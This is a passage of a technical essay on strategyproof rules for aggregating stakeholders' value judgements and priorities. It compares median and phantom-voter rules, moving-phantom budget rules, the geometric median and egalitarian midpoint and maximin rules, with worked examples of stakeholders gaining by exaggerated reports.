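The median belongs to a large family of strategyproof rules for combining reports. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, weakened the assumptions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and found every such rule for single-peaked preferences. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, give the result in its usual form. With n stakeholders, an anonymous rule is strategyproof if and only if it returns the median of the n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers. The designer chooses these fixed numbers, which Moulin called phantom voters, before seeing any reports.

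The table shows what different phantoms do to the reports 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, whose mean is 0.6.

| Four phantoms | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Ordinary median | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | Lowest report | 0.1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | Highest report | 0.9 |
| 0, ½, ½, 1 | ½ if the reports surround it, otherwise the report nearest to it | 0.5 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | Always ½ | 0.5 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | Uniform phantoms | 0.67 |

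The proof that the median is strategyproof still works when some of the votes are fixed, so these rules are strategyproof too. Jennings and colleagues explain why there are no other strategyproof rules. Suppose a stakeholder's report lies below the result of a strategyproof rule. Replacing it with the bottom of the scale cannot change the result, because otherwise somebody with suitable single-peaked preferences would gain from making that switch or the reverse one. Likewise, any report above the result can move to the top without changing the result. The rule is therefore determined by its results when everyone reports an extreme. If it is anonymous, only the number of stakeholders at the top matters. That number runs from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 results, called the phantoms.

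With uniform phantoms, the consensus is the highest number y such that a share of at least y of the stakeholders report y or more. They suit a designer who would otherwise choose the mean (p = 2). Jennings and colleagues show that if every position on the scale is equally likely, no strategyproof rule achieves smaller squared distances on average.

### Ties among an even number of stakeholders

With an even number of stakeholders, the median is usually an interval, and some ways of choosing a point within it reward misreporting. In the European data of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the interval runs from Lithuania's 0.48 to Russia's 0.51, and many people would take the point halfway between them, 0.495. If Lithuania then reports 0.46, the middle two reports become 0.46 and 0.51, and the consensus falls to 0.485. The distance between the consensus and Lithuania's true value shrinks from 0.015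 to 0.005. If Lithuania reported honestly, Russia could do even better by reporting 0.54, which would move the halfway point to its true value of 0.51.

Breaking ties by a fixed rule removes the incentive to misreport. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations*, always takes the lower of the two middle reports, which is equivalent to a particular choice of phantoms. For the 34 countries, this gives 0.48 and puts permissiveness first, while always taking the higher report gives 0.51 and puts religiosity first.

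In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) avoid favouring either side by placing one phantom at ½, so the rule picks the point in the interval closest to ½. The European consensus would then be 0.5, with neither value ahead, which seems right for countries that split seventeen to seventeen.

A numerical solver may not follow such a tie-breaking rule. Linear programming, which Lera-Leri and colleagues name as a way to solve the p = 1 problem, may return any point in the interval, and their 0.504 is neither an endpoint nor the midpoint. If the returned point shifts when Lithuania or Russia changes its report, the published method is manipulable even though the median is not. Adding an explicit tie-break to the code would prevent this.

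### Several entries at once

If no constraint links the entries, each entry of the utilitarian consensus is a separate median of the values reported for it. A misreport can only move an entry away from the stakeholder's true position or leave it unchanged, so it doesn't help the stakeholder, however they measure distance and even if they care far more about some entries than others.

The entries have to be separable, meaning that a stakeholder's favourite position in one entry does not depend on the consensus in another. For example, a stakeholder might want surveillance judged harshly under privacy if safety gets a high priority, as a counterweight, and mildly otherwise. Their best report on surveillance then depends on the consensus on safety, which they have not seen.

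Once there are two entries, groups can also gain by trading. Suppose A holds (1, 0.5), B holds (0.5, 1) and C holds (0, 0). The medians are (0.5, 0.5), at a straight-line distance of 0.5 from both A and B. If A reports (1, 0.7) and B reports (0.7, 1), the consensus becomes (0.7, 0.7), and both distances fall to 0.36. Each gives up an exact match on one entry to bring the consensus closer to their value on the other.

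With three or more values, the medians of the pairwise priorities can also form a majority cycle, which leaves the consensus without a ranking. *Strategy-proof aggregation rules in median semilattices with applications to preference aggregation* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2022) extends the median idea to whole rankings that may contain ties. The resulting rule is strategyproof for stakeholders who never prefer a result to another that lies between it and their own ranking, in a technical sense of "between".

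### Weights that must add up to 1

Even when each stakeholder's weights must add up to 1, the medians may not. In an earlier example, they added up to only 0.3. If three stakeholders each put all their weight on a different value, the medians are 0, 0 and 0.

Rescaling the medians to add up to 1 is impossible in that case, and in others it lets stakeholders gain by misreporting. Suppose the honest reports are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The medians are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). This is a total distance of 0.9 from the first stakeholder's values. If that stakeholder reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead, all three medians are 0.1, the rescaled result is one third each, and the distance from their true values falls to about 0.73.

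Research on dividing public budgets has dealt with the same problem, because shares of a budget also add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues solve it with moving phantoms. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise together on a fixed schedule, which raises the medians. The phantoms stop when the medians add up to 1.

In one of their schedules, which they call independent markets, the phantoms are equally spaced, starting from 0, and the spacing grows. Their example has three stakeholders, so it needs four phantoms. With the alternatives renamed as privacy, safety and fairness, A reports (0, 0.5, 0.5), B reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and C reports (0.9, 0, 0.1).

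| Phantoms | Privacy | Safety | Fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The consensus is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), at a total distance of 0.8 from A.

In this example, a stakeholder who tries to exploit the movement of the phantoms ends up worse off. Suppose A, who wants more weight on fairness, reports (0, 0, 1). With the phantoms held still, the only change is that safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2, which is 0.2 further from what A wants. The medians now total 0.8, so the phantoms rise until the total is 1, giving (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This rise brings safety and fairness 0.05 closer to A's values each but takes privacy 0.1 further away, so A finishes at a distance of 1.0, compared with 0.8 after an honest report.

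The general proof follows the same two stages. If the phantoms are held fixed, a misreport can only harm the stakeholder who makes it. The phantoms' movement then shifts the weights by no more than the total harm, so even if all of that shift helps the stakeholder, it can only cancel the harm.

This proof adds up gains and losses across the values, so it depends on total distance. If A cared only about fairness, the same misreport would benefit A, because it raises fairness from 0.2 to 0.25. Ordinary medians of unconstrained entries do not have this weakness.

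The utilitarian consensus belongs to the family. Its phantoms rise from 0 to 1 one at a time, and it minimises total distance, breaking ties in favour of the most equal division. In the example, it gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), with a total disagreement of 2.0 across the three stakeholders, compared with 2.2 for independent markets. For the three stakeholders who each back a single value, it gives each value a weight of one third. A designer can therefore keep p = 1, require weights that add up to 1, and still have a strategyproof rule.

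The independent markets rule can also return a consensus that every stakeholder likes less than some alternative. If two stakeholders report (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Freeman and colleagues prove that the utilitarian rule is the only moving-phantom rule that always avoids this. Their proof requires at least as many values as the square of the number of stakeholders, so it does not cover a city with thousands of residents and a handful of values.

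They left open whether other strategyproof rules exist. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found some for three or more values. The known worst-case bounds on fairness apply to these rules too, as they do to every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats all stakeholders and all values alike.

### The geometric median

The geometric median also keeps the weights adding up to 1. It treats each value system as a point in space and chooses the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the reports. U_p at p = 1 instead adds up the gaps entry by entry, although the two agree on a single scale. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports, so it preserves any total they all share. For the three stakeholders who each back one value, it also gives each value a weight of one third.

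*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes this median as a balance of forces. Every stakeholder pulls the consensus towards their report with the same strength, however far away the report is, and the consensus rests where the pulls cancel out. The paper presents this equal strength as a principle of fairness, "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

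*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the median unchanged, so a stakeholder gains nothing by exaggerating in the same direction. But they can still change the direction in which their report pulls the median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders, one of whom is so far to the right that their pull always points right. The three pulls are equal and cancel out at the consensus, so they must be 120 degrees apart there. If the second stakeholder is at (0, 0), the consensus must lie on a line that rises from that point at 60 degrees. If the third stakeholder reports their true position, (0, 1.73), the consensus is (0.5, 0.87), a distance of 1 from that position. If they instead report about (0.25, 2.17), the consensus moves to (0.75, 1.30),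 the point on the line closest to their true position, and the distance falls to 0.87. An honest report therefore leaves them about 1.15 times as far from the consensus as their best misreport does.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the factor by which a stakeholder can gain from misreporting has no upper limit in general. Their construction requires the other reports to lie almost along a line and the stakeholder's true position to be in a very precise place, and they consider strong incentives to misreport unlikely in practice.

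A more reassuring result holds for large groups. Suppose the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution over at least five entries. If the group is large enough, almost certainly no misreport can gain by a factor much above 1 + α. Here α reflects how lopsided opinion is, measured by how unevenly average distance rises in different directions from the consensus. It is 0 if the distance rises equally in all directions, and between 0.25 and 3 if it rises four times as sharply in one direction as in another.

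Even a large factor may matter little here, because one stakeholder in a large group can move the consensus only slightly. Only a stakeholder whose true position is already very close to the consensus can make a large proportional gain.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 500,000 reports on two entries and a bloc of 5,000 stakeholders who shared a target. The bloc's largest gain grew as opinion became more lopsided. They argue that polarisation could also reinforce itself, because the best misreport tends to lie closer to the most polarised dimension. If everybody misreports, the reports become more lopsided and the incentive to misreport grows.

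They propose weakening pulls along polarised dimensions before computing the result. This can restore strategyproofness in large groups if the adjustment matches what the stakeholder cares about, but they leave open how to find such an adjustment and whether one always exists.

When the entries do not have to add up to a fixed total, the designer can avoid these problems by taking the median of each entry. This can increase the sum of straight-line distances, but Gravin and Jia (2025) prove in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* that the sum is never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible, however many entries there are. The best earlier guarantee was the square root of the number of entries, or about 2.8 for a value system with eight judgements.

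### What a median ignores

The main objection to the utilitarian consensus is that a bare majority can decide everything, even when every report is honest. A median doesn't depend on how far away the stakeholders on either side are, which makes exaggeration useless but also gives a bare majority this power. For example, the median of the 34 countries would be the same if Georgia's priority for religiosity were 0.52 instead of 0.94. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe p = 1 as the point of view of the majority.

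Freeman and colleagues give an example in which a hundred people want the whole budget to go to one project and ninety-nine want it all to go to another. The utilitarian rule gives the first project everything. The result is also fragile, because in a group split exactly in half, one person who changes sides can decide the whole outcome.

On a single scale, uniform phantoms answer the objection and remain strategyproof. They would give the first project 100/199 of the money, about 50.3%, and one person changing sides would move that share by about half a percentage point. They are the only phantoms that always divide the money in proportion to support when each person backs only one project. The independent markets mechanism has this property for any number of projects or values.

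Proportionality increases total disagreement. With a hundred people against ninety-nine, the increase is tiny: total disagreement on the scale rises from 99 to about 99.5. With two hundred against one hundred, it rises from 100 to about 133. Preliminary simulations by Freeman and colleagues suggest that the independent markets mechanism reflects the full range of opinion better than the utilitarian rule, but also tends to pull the result towards an equal division.

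## The case against the egalitarian consensus: it rewards exaggeration

The egalitarian consensus stops a bare majority from deciding everything, as it can under a median. On a single scale, it sits halfway between the two extreme reports, so no majority, however large, can pull it all the way to the majority's position. But a stakeholder's report is the only evidence of how far they are from the consensus. Stakeholders can therefore pull the consensus towards them by overstating their positions, which makes them look worse off than they are.

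### One false report among 34 countries

In the European example of Lera-Leri and colleagues, the egalitarian consensus of 0.58, halfway between Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, puts religiosity ahead of permissiveness. If Czechia had reported 0 instead, the midpoint would fall to 0.47 and permissiveness would come first. The consensus would then be 0.25 from Czechia's true value instead of 0.36. The same false report would lower the mean only from 0.534 to 0.528, and it would not change the median, because Czechia is below the median either way.

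Every other country except Slovakia, whose true priority is already 0.58, could gain by doing something similar. Nineteen of the 34 have a true priority below 0.58 and could pull the midpoint down by reporting less than 0.22. Fourteen are above 0.58 and could pull it up by reporting more than 0.94. Lithuania, at 0.48, could get exactly the consensus it wants by reporting 0.02, and Azerbaijan, at 0.60, could do so by reporting 0.98.

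These misreports also require little information. A country that knows the two extreme reports can calculate its best misreport with one subtraction, whereas under the Kemeny rule a stakeholder may need to know how the group divides on every pair of values.

A fallback option does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Qin, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility*, study where to put a second facility on a line when one already stands at 0 and each person uses whichever is nearer. With people at −3 and 4, a rule that minimizes the largest distance builds at 4, and the largest distance is 3. If the first person claims to be at −5, the rule builds at −5. That person's distance falls from 3 to 2, and the other person's rises from 0 to 4. A city that added a second set of norms for the people its first set served worst would face the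 same problem.

### How much one report counts at each value of p

Between the median and the midpoint lie all the rules with p between 1 and infinity, and the influence of a single report under each of them follows from the formula for the consensus. The consensus c minimises Σ_i w_i |r_i − c|^p. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the upward and downward pulls balance:

Σ_i w_i · sign(r_i − c) · |r_i − c|^(p−1) = 0

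If one report r_j moves slightly, c has to move as well to restore the balance. Differentiating the equation with respect to r_j and solving for the change in c gives

dc/dr_j = w_j |r_j − c|^(p−2) / Σ_i w_i |r_i − c|^(p−2)

This is stakeholder j's share of total influence, and the shares add up to 1. If the share is 0.05, raising the report by 0.01 raises the consensus by about 0.0005.

At p = 2 the distances cancel, and each stakeholder's share is their influence weight divided by the total weight. Above p = 2 the share grows with distance, so a stakeholder who exaggerates moves the consensus and also gains influence over it. Below p = 2 the share shrinks with distance, so at p = 1.5 a report 0.4 away from the consensus has half the influence of one 0.1 away. The share never reaches zero for a stakeholder who disagrees with the consensus, which is why every rule with p above 1 is manipulable.

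The table applies the formula to the 34 countries, with equal influence weights.

| p | Honest consensus | Consensus if Czechia reports 0 | Czechia's share of influence when honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.528 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.570 | 0.481 | 22% |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.470 | 50% |

At p = 4, Czechia's share of the influence rises from 7.7% to about 17% as its report falls from 0.22 to 0, and the second half of that fall raises the share more than the first. At p = 10, Georgia and Czechia together hold well over half of the influence, and Lithuania holds almost none. The false report puts permissiveness first at p = 10 but not at p = 4.

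A designer who wants an egalitarian result does not have to set p to infinity. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest finding the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results, and treating anything above it as leaning egalitarian. When they weight countries by population, p = 2.5 already leans egalitarian for the judgements, though not for the priorities. At that value, a stakeholder's influence grows only with the square root of their distance from the consensus, so stakeholders still gain from exaggerating, but much less than when p is infinite.

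### Influence weights stop mattering

Influence weights lose their effect as p grows, and Lera-Leri and colleagues note that the effect disappears at p = infinity. Because U_p takes a p-th root, a weight of w effectively multiplies a gap by w^(1/p). A weight of 0.001 multiplies the gap by about 0.03 at p = 2, 0.5 at p = 10 and 0.93 at p = 100.

Suppose one stakeholder reports 0, another reports 1, and the second has a thousand times the weight of the first. The consensus is 0.999 at p = 2, about 0.91 at p = 4 and about 0.68 at p = 10. At p = ∞ it is 0.5, as if the two had equal weight.

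The smallest stakeholder can therefore distort the egalitarian consensus as much as the largest. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people and a true priority of 0.40, would move the midpoint from 0.58 to 0.47 by reporting 0. Germany, with more than 80 million people and a true priority of 0.36, would cause the same shift by reporting 0. Under a population-weighted mean, Iceland's lie would move the result by about 0.0002 and Germany's by about 0.04.

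An egalitarian rule ignores size partly to stop large groups from outweighing small ones. But a small group gets the same influence whether or not its report is honest. A designer who distrusts a stakeholder's report can't limit the damage by giving it a small weight, so the only protection is to leave the stakeholder out.

### What happens when everyone exaggerates

One false report among 33 honest ones is an artificial case. If Czechia has a reason to exaggerate, so do most of the others, and each will respond to what the rest report. In such cases economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

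Suppose the midpoint rule is used on a scale from 0 to 1, and some stakeholders' true positions are below 0.5 while others' are above. If the consensus is above 0.5, the lowest report must be above 0, because the highest cannot exceed 1. Any stakeholder whose true position is below 0.5 can then pull the consensus down by reporting a value below the current lowest. By the same argument, a consensus below 0.5 is also unstable, so the only equilibrium consensus is 0.5, whatever the stakeholders' exact values. If all the true positions are on one side of 0.5, the consensus settles at the one closest to 0.5.

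For the European countries this means a tie between religiosity and permissiveness. The judgements run from −1 to 1, and their centre, 0, means that an action neither promotes nor demotes the value. In the European data, each of the four judgements of adoption and divorce has at least one country on each side of 0, so all four would end at 0 and a norm-setter would learn only that the countries disagree.

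The stable result also depends on the endpoints the designer chooses for the scale. If countries could report only numbers between 0.2 and 1, a range that covers all their true priorities, the consensus would settle at 0.6 and religiosity would win.

Exaggeration also defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose 90 of 100 stakeholders hold 0.1 and the other ten hold 0.6. If they all report honestly, the consensus is the midpoint, 0.35, and nobody is more than 0.25 away from it. If they all exaggerate, the consensus moves to 0.5, and 90 people are 0.4 away from it.

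#### The mean

The mean is less vulnerable to exaggeration. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, derived its equilibrium when everyone reports strategically. A stakeholder who finds the result too low raises their report until the result suits them or the report reaches 1. One who finds it too high lowers their report until the result suits them or the report reaches 0. In equilibrium, everyone whose true position is above the result reports 1, and everyone whose true position is below it reports 0. Only a stakeholder whose true position is exactly the result may report something in between.

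When stakeholders report strategically, the consensus is always the median of their true positions and the evenly spaced numbers 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of stakeholders. With equal influence weights, this is the strategyproof rule with uniform phantoms. With unequal weights, cumulative weights replace the evenly spaced numbers. For example, three stakeholders at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have a true mean of 0.6, but they end up reporting 0, 1 and 1, which gives 0.67. Among the 34 countries, Russia and the sixteen above it would report 1 and the other seventeen would report 0, which gives 0.50 instead of the true mean of 0.534.

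For large groups, Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate how far the strategic result y can be from the true mean. A share y of the stakeholders report 1, so that share must hold positions of y or more. The true mean is lowest if they all hold exactly y and the rest hold 0, which gives y². It is highest if they all hold 1 and the rest hold y, which gives 2y − y². With a true mean of 0.5, the strategic result must therefore lie between about 0.29 and 0.71, which is at most about 0.21 from the true mean.

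They compare this with the median, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 when the true mean is 0.5. For true means between 0.25 and 0.75, a mean distorted by exaggeration has a smaller worst-case error than an honest median when the aim is to approximate the average opinion. The median is sometimes closer, however. In one of their examples, 60% of a population is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% hold exactly 0.4. The true mean is 0.28, the median is about 0.33, and the strategic mean is 0.4.

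Renault and Trannoy also point to a real system that works like a weighted mean. French firms must pay a training tax, but they can choose how to divide it among schools and training programmes. Firms, particularly small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the prediction of extreme reports, although a firm that cares about only one school would do the same without exaggerating.

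#### Other values of p

*An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) extends the result to any rule that treats stakeholders alike, can produce every outcome on the scale, and responds continuously and in the right direction when a stakeholder changes their report. Under such a rule, strategic reporting by n stakeholders leads to a stable outcome, which is the median of their true positions and n − 1 other numbers. These numbers are what the rule returns when k stakeholders report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom, for every k from 1 to n − 1.

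Applied to the formula for U_p with equal weights, the numbers are

k^q / (k^q + (n − k)^q), with q = 1/(p − 1)

At p = 2 this is k/n, which gives the evenly spaced phantoms. As p grows, the phantoms bunch together around 0.5. As p falls towards 1, they move to the two ends of the scale and leave the ordinary median. The table shows the result for the group with 90 stakeholders at 0.1 and ten at 0.6.

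| p | Everyone honest | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Infinity | 0.35 | 0.50 |

At p = 2, exaggeration deprives the minority of the small concession that the mean of honest reports would have given them. At higher values of p, it helps them, because they have more room to exaggerate in their preferred direction than the majority does, and reports far from the consensus count for more.

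Yamamura concludes that strategic reporting leads to a result that some strategyproof rule would have produced from honest reports, but that no rule of this kind lets a designer get the mean or the midpoint of the true positions from strategic stakeholders. Choosing the midpoint amounts to choosing a strategyproof rule with its phantoms at 0.5, and a designer could adopt that rule openly.

Yamamura also makes a case against the median. If every stakeholder reports 0.9, nobody can change the median alone, so these reports are an equilibrium even if everyone's true position is 0.2. The mean has no such equilibria. It has only one equilibrium result, and almost always only one set of reports that leads to it. Yamamura cites experiments in which many subjects did not report truthfully under strategyproof rules, and concludes that which kind of rule works better in practice is an open question.

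Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, answer this objection by assuming that a stakeholder who could get an equally good result with a more honest report submits the more honest one. That assumption removes the equilibrium at 0.9. When no constraint links the entries, the median rule then always returns a median of the honest positions, even if the tie-break leaves some room for manipulation.

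Under the mean, strategic reporting can multiply the total squared distance by a factor proportional to the number of stakeholders. Suppose one stakeholder out of ten holds 0.1 and the others hold 0. The honest mean is 0.01, but the first stakeholder can raise it to 0.1 by reporting 1, which makes the total squared distance ten times as large. The absolute change in this example is small, which is why the worst-case factor looks more alarming than the bound of 0.21.

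#### Several entries

With several entries, exaggeration can leave everyone worse off, whereas on a single scale a change in the consensus that hurts one stakeholder helps another. Bailey and Tovey give an example with two entries and stakeholders at (0, 0), (0, 1/3) and (1/3, 0). The honest mean is (1/9, 1/9). The second stakeholder wants a higher number in the second entry and reports (0, 1), while the third wants a higher number in the first entry and reports (1, 0). The mean becomes (1/3, 1/3). Each of them now has their preferred number in the entry they exaggerated, but the other's exaggeration has moved the remaining entry further from the number they prefer. Their straight-line distance from the consensus rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the first stakeholder's rises from 0.16 to 0.47.

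The midpoint rule ends at the same point. With honest reports, the midpoint is (1/6, 1/6), which is 0.24 from each of the three stakeholders. After the second and third exaggerate, it moves to (1/3, 1/3), which is further from all three. All three would be better off agreeing to report honestly, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

### At infinity the formula does not settle every entry

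With several entries, the p = infinity formula determines only the entry with the widest disagreement, which is why the published consensus for permissiveness and divorce could be 0.234 when the midpoint is 0.155. For religiosity and divorce, all values from −0.215 to 0.275 are equally good under the formula, so it doesn't determine whether divorce promotes or demotes religiosity in the consensus. As with the ties at p = 1, linear programming may return any of these values, so two cities with identical reports and the same published method could end up with different norms.

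This freedom gives stakeholders another way to gain. For religiosity and divorce, the published consensus is 0.029, and Georgia holds the lowest position, −0.50. If Georgia reports −1, the reports on this entry range from −1 to Sweden's 0.56. This is now the widest disagreement on any entry, so the consensus for this entry must be the midpoint, −0.22. Every value the software could have returned before was further from Georgia's true position, so Georgia gains from the lie on this entry whichever solution the software would have chosen.

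The simplest repair is to take the midpoint of every entry separately, which is the limit of the solutions for finite p as p increases. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) describes the same limit in filter design, where engineers also minimise the largest error. Taking separate midpoints makes the result unique and stops a report on one entry from affecting another, but Georgia's lie would still move the consensus on divorce from 0.03 to −0.22.

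## The defence of egalitarian rules: some misreports never pay

Stakeholders gain by exaggerating under the midpoint rule because a numerical scale leaves them room to do so. A yes-or-no question leaves less room, since nobody can answer more strongly than "no". Research on yes-or-no judgements also helps defend egalitarian rules by showing that, under some of them, a stakeholder never gains by abstaining or by reporting the exact opposite of their view. The strength of this defence depends on which other misreports still benefit a stakeholder.

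### Yes-or-no judgements and two egalitarian aims

Suppose a city asks stakeholders whether a proposed norm protects privacy, whether it protects safety, and whether the city should adopt it, and everyone thinks the city should adopt it exactly when it protects both. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the only consistent views are then 111, 100, 010 and 000.

Links like this matter because majorities can break them. If three stakeholders hold 111, 100 and 010, majorities agree that the norm protects privacy and that it protects safety, but a majority opposes adopting it. The majority cycles among rankings are a case of the same problem, because a ranking is a set of answers to questions such as "Does safety come before privacy?", and those answers must be consistent.

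The Hamming distance between two judgements is the number of questions on which they differ, so 100 and 111 are at distance 2. For rankings, it equals the Kemeny distance. Work in this field usually assumes distance-based preferences that use this measure.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) defines two egalitarian aims. A rule meets the maximin aim if it always minimises the largest distance between any stakeholder and the consensus, as the p = infinity consensus does for numbers. It meets the equity aim if it always minimises the difference between the largest and smallest of these distances. The table applies both aims to a city with two stakeholders, one holding 111 and the other 010.

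| Possible consensus | Distance from 111 | Distance from 010 | Largest distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The maximin aim allows 111, 010 or 100, while equity requires 100. Choosing 100 over 111 hurts the first stakeholder without helping the second. Botan and colleagues accept such results in some settings, giving the example of a kindergarten teacher who would rather buy toys that disappoint all the children equally than toys that make some of them envious.

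The two aims can also conflict. Suppose the only permitted judgements are 1110, 0111 and 0000, and two stakeholders hold the first two. Equity requires 0000, which is at distance 3 from both stakeholders' judgements, while maximin requires 1110 or 0111, which are at distance 2 from each other.

### Every rule that meets either aim is manipulable

No strategyproof rule meets either aim. *Egalitarian judgment aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2023), which corrects and extends the 2021 paper, proves this with four permitted judgements: 0000, 1000, 1100 and 1111. The digits could be a person's answers when a city asks whether cameras promote safety at junctions, in side streets, in parks and on buses. Anyone who sees a benefit in side streets then also sees one at junctions, and anyone who sees a benefit in parks or on buses sees one everywhere.

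Stakeholder A holds 1100 and stakeholder B holds 0000. The table shows how far each possible consensus is from the two reports, first when A is honest and then when A falsely reports 1111.

| Possible consensus | A honest: distance from A's and B's reports | A reports 1111: distance from A's and B's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| 1000 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 1100 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
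| 1111 | 2 and 4 | 0 and 4 |

When A is honest, 1000 is the only result that meets either aim. After A's false report, the only such result is 1100, which is exactly what A believes. Any rule that meets either aim must return these results, so A can manipulate every such rule.

This is the exaggeration that works under the midpoint rule. The logical links between the four yes-or-no questions place the four judgements along a line, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 4. A moves the middle from 1 to 2 by reporting 4 instead of 2.

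Botan and colleagues note that their counterexamples fail for some natural sets of questions, including those that make up a ranking and those with no logical links. Other work on these cases gives little support to the egalitarian side. Athanasoglou's Rawlsian rule, which refines the maximin aim for rankings, can be manipulated with only three values, and research on approval voting has found profitable misreports where the questions are independent.

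### Abstaining and reporting the opposite

A stakeholder can try to manipulate the consensus by abstaining or by reporting the opposite of their view on every question. Botan and colleagues prove that neither tactic ever benefits the stakeholder under a maximin rule, but that both sometimes do under every equity rule.

The first case is abstaining. Suppose a maximin rule can return X when a stakeholder reports honestly and Y when they abstain, and that the stakeholder's true view is closer to Y than to X.

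1. Since the rule returns Y in the stakeholder's absence, the largest distance among the others is no greater for Y than for X.
2. An honest report adds one distance to each side of the comparison, and the distance it adds for Y is smaller. Even with the stakeholder included, Y's largest distance is therefore no greater than X's.
3. If Y's largest distance is now strictly smaller, the rule cannot return X, which contradicts the starting assumption.
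4. If the two are equal, X and Y must also have tied among the others. They then tie whether or not the stakeholder takes part, so abstaining does not replace X with Y.

The argument about opposite reports is similar. If there are m questions, a result that differs from a stakeholder's view on d of them differs from the opposite view on m − d. An honest report therefore counts in favour of Y, and the opposite report in favour of X. If the rule returns X after the honest report, the others' largest distance can't be greater for X than for Y. If it returns Y after the opposite report, the others' largest distance can't be greater for Y than for X. So the others' largest distance is the same for both results, and the stakeholder's own distance was too small to break the tie either time.

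The proof has a gap in its treatment of ties. Botan and colleagues state the theorem for every rule that meets the maximin aim, but the proof works only for rules that return all tied results or break ties in a fixed order. A rule could meet the aim and still reward a stakeholder for not taking part if it broke a tie towards X when they took part and towards Y, which they prefer, when they did not. A designer can easily avoid this.

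Equity rules fail because they can favour a result that everyone dislikes equally. In the counterexample by Botan and colleagues, the permitted judgements are 00000, 10000, 00110, 01110 and 11111, and three stakeholders hold 00000, 01110 and 11111. The judgement 00110 has the smallest gap, 2, and is at distance 2 from the first stakeholder. If that stakeholder abstains, an equity rule must return 10000, which is at distance 4 from both of the others and so has a gap of 0. This result is at distance 1 from the first stakeholder. If only the first two stakeholders take part, the first can also reduce their distance from 2 to 1 by reporting 11111, the opposite of their view.

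Protection against abstaining has some practical value, because in a city where few residents take part, nobody should have reason to regret doing so. But the sum rule offers the same protection, and the proof still works with the total distance in place of the largest. This rule returns the permitted judgement with the smallest total distance to the reports, so it is the utilitarian rule in this setting. The results therefore favour maximin over equity, but give no reason to prefer maximin to a utilitarian consensus.

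Protection against opposite reports is less useful, partly because a stakeholder often could not submit one. In the example of the city's norm, the opposite of 100 is 011, which breaks the link between the questions. And a stakeholder who wants more influence over a maximin rule is likely to exaggerate, as A did with the cameras. A's false report matched the truth about junctions and side streets but overstated the benefit in parks and on buses, and neither test covers that kind of lie.

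### Merging goals

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, give a comparison less favourable to egalitarian rules. In their setting, a stakeholder reports a set of acceptable outcomes, each a list of yes-or-no answers. An outcome's distance from a stakeholder is its distance from the nearest outcome they accept. The sum rule returns the outcomes with the smallest total distance. Their egalitarian rule, leximax, minimises the largest distance first, then the next largest, as Athanasoglou's Rawlsian rule does for rankings. Sum and leximax both return all tied outcomes.

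Because a rule may return several outcomes, the paper uses three main measures to judge when a stakeholder is better off: whether at least one returned outcome is acceptable, whether all of them are, and what share of them are. For stakeholders who can't get anything acceptable, it adds a fourth measure, the distance to the nearest returned outcome.

They also compare two distances between outcomes, the Hamming distance and one that is 0 if the outcomes are identical and 1 if they differ. The table gives their results for a would-be liar whose goals only one outcome satisfies.

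| What the stakeholder wants | Sum rule, Hamming distance | Leximax rule, Hamming distance | Either rule, all-or-nothing distance |
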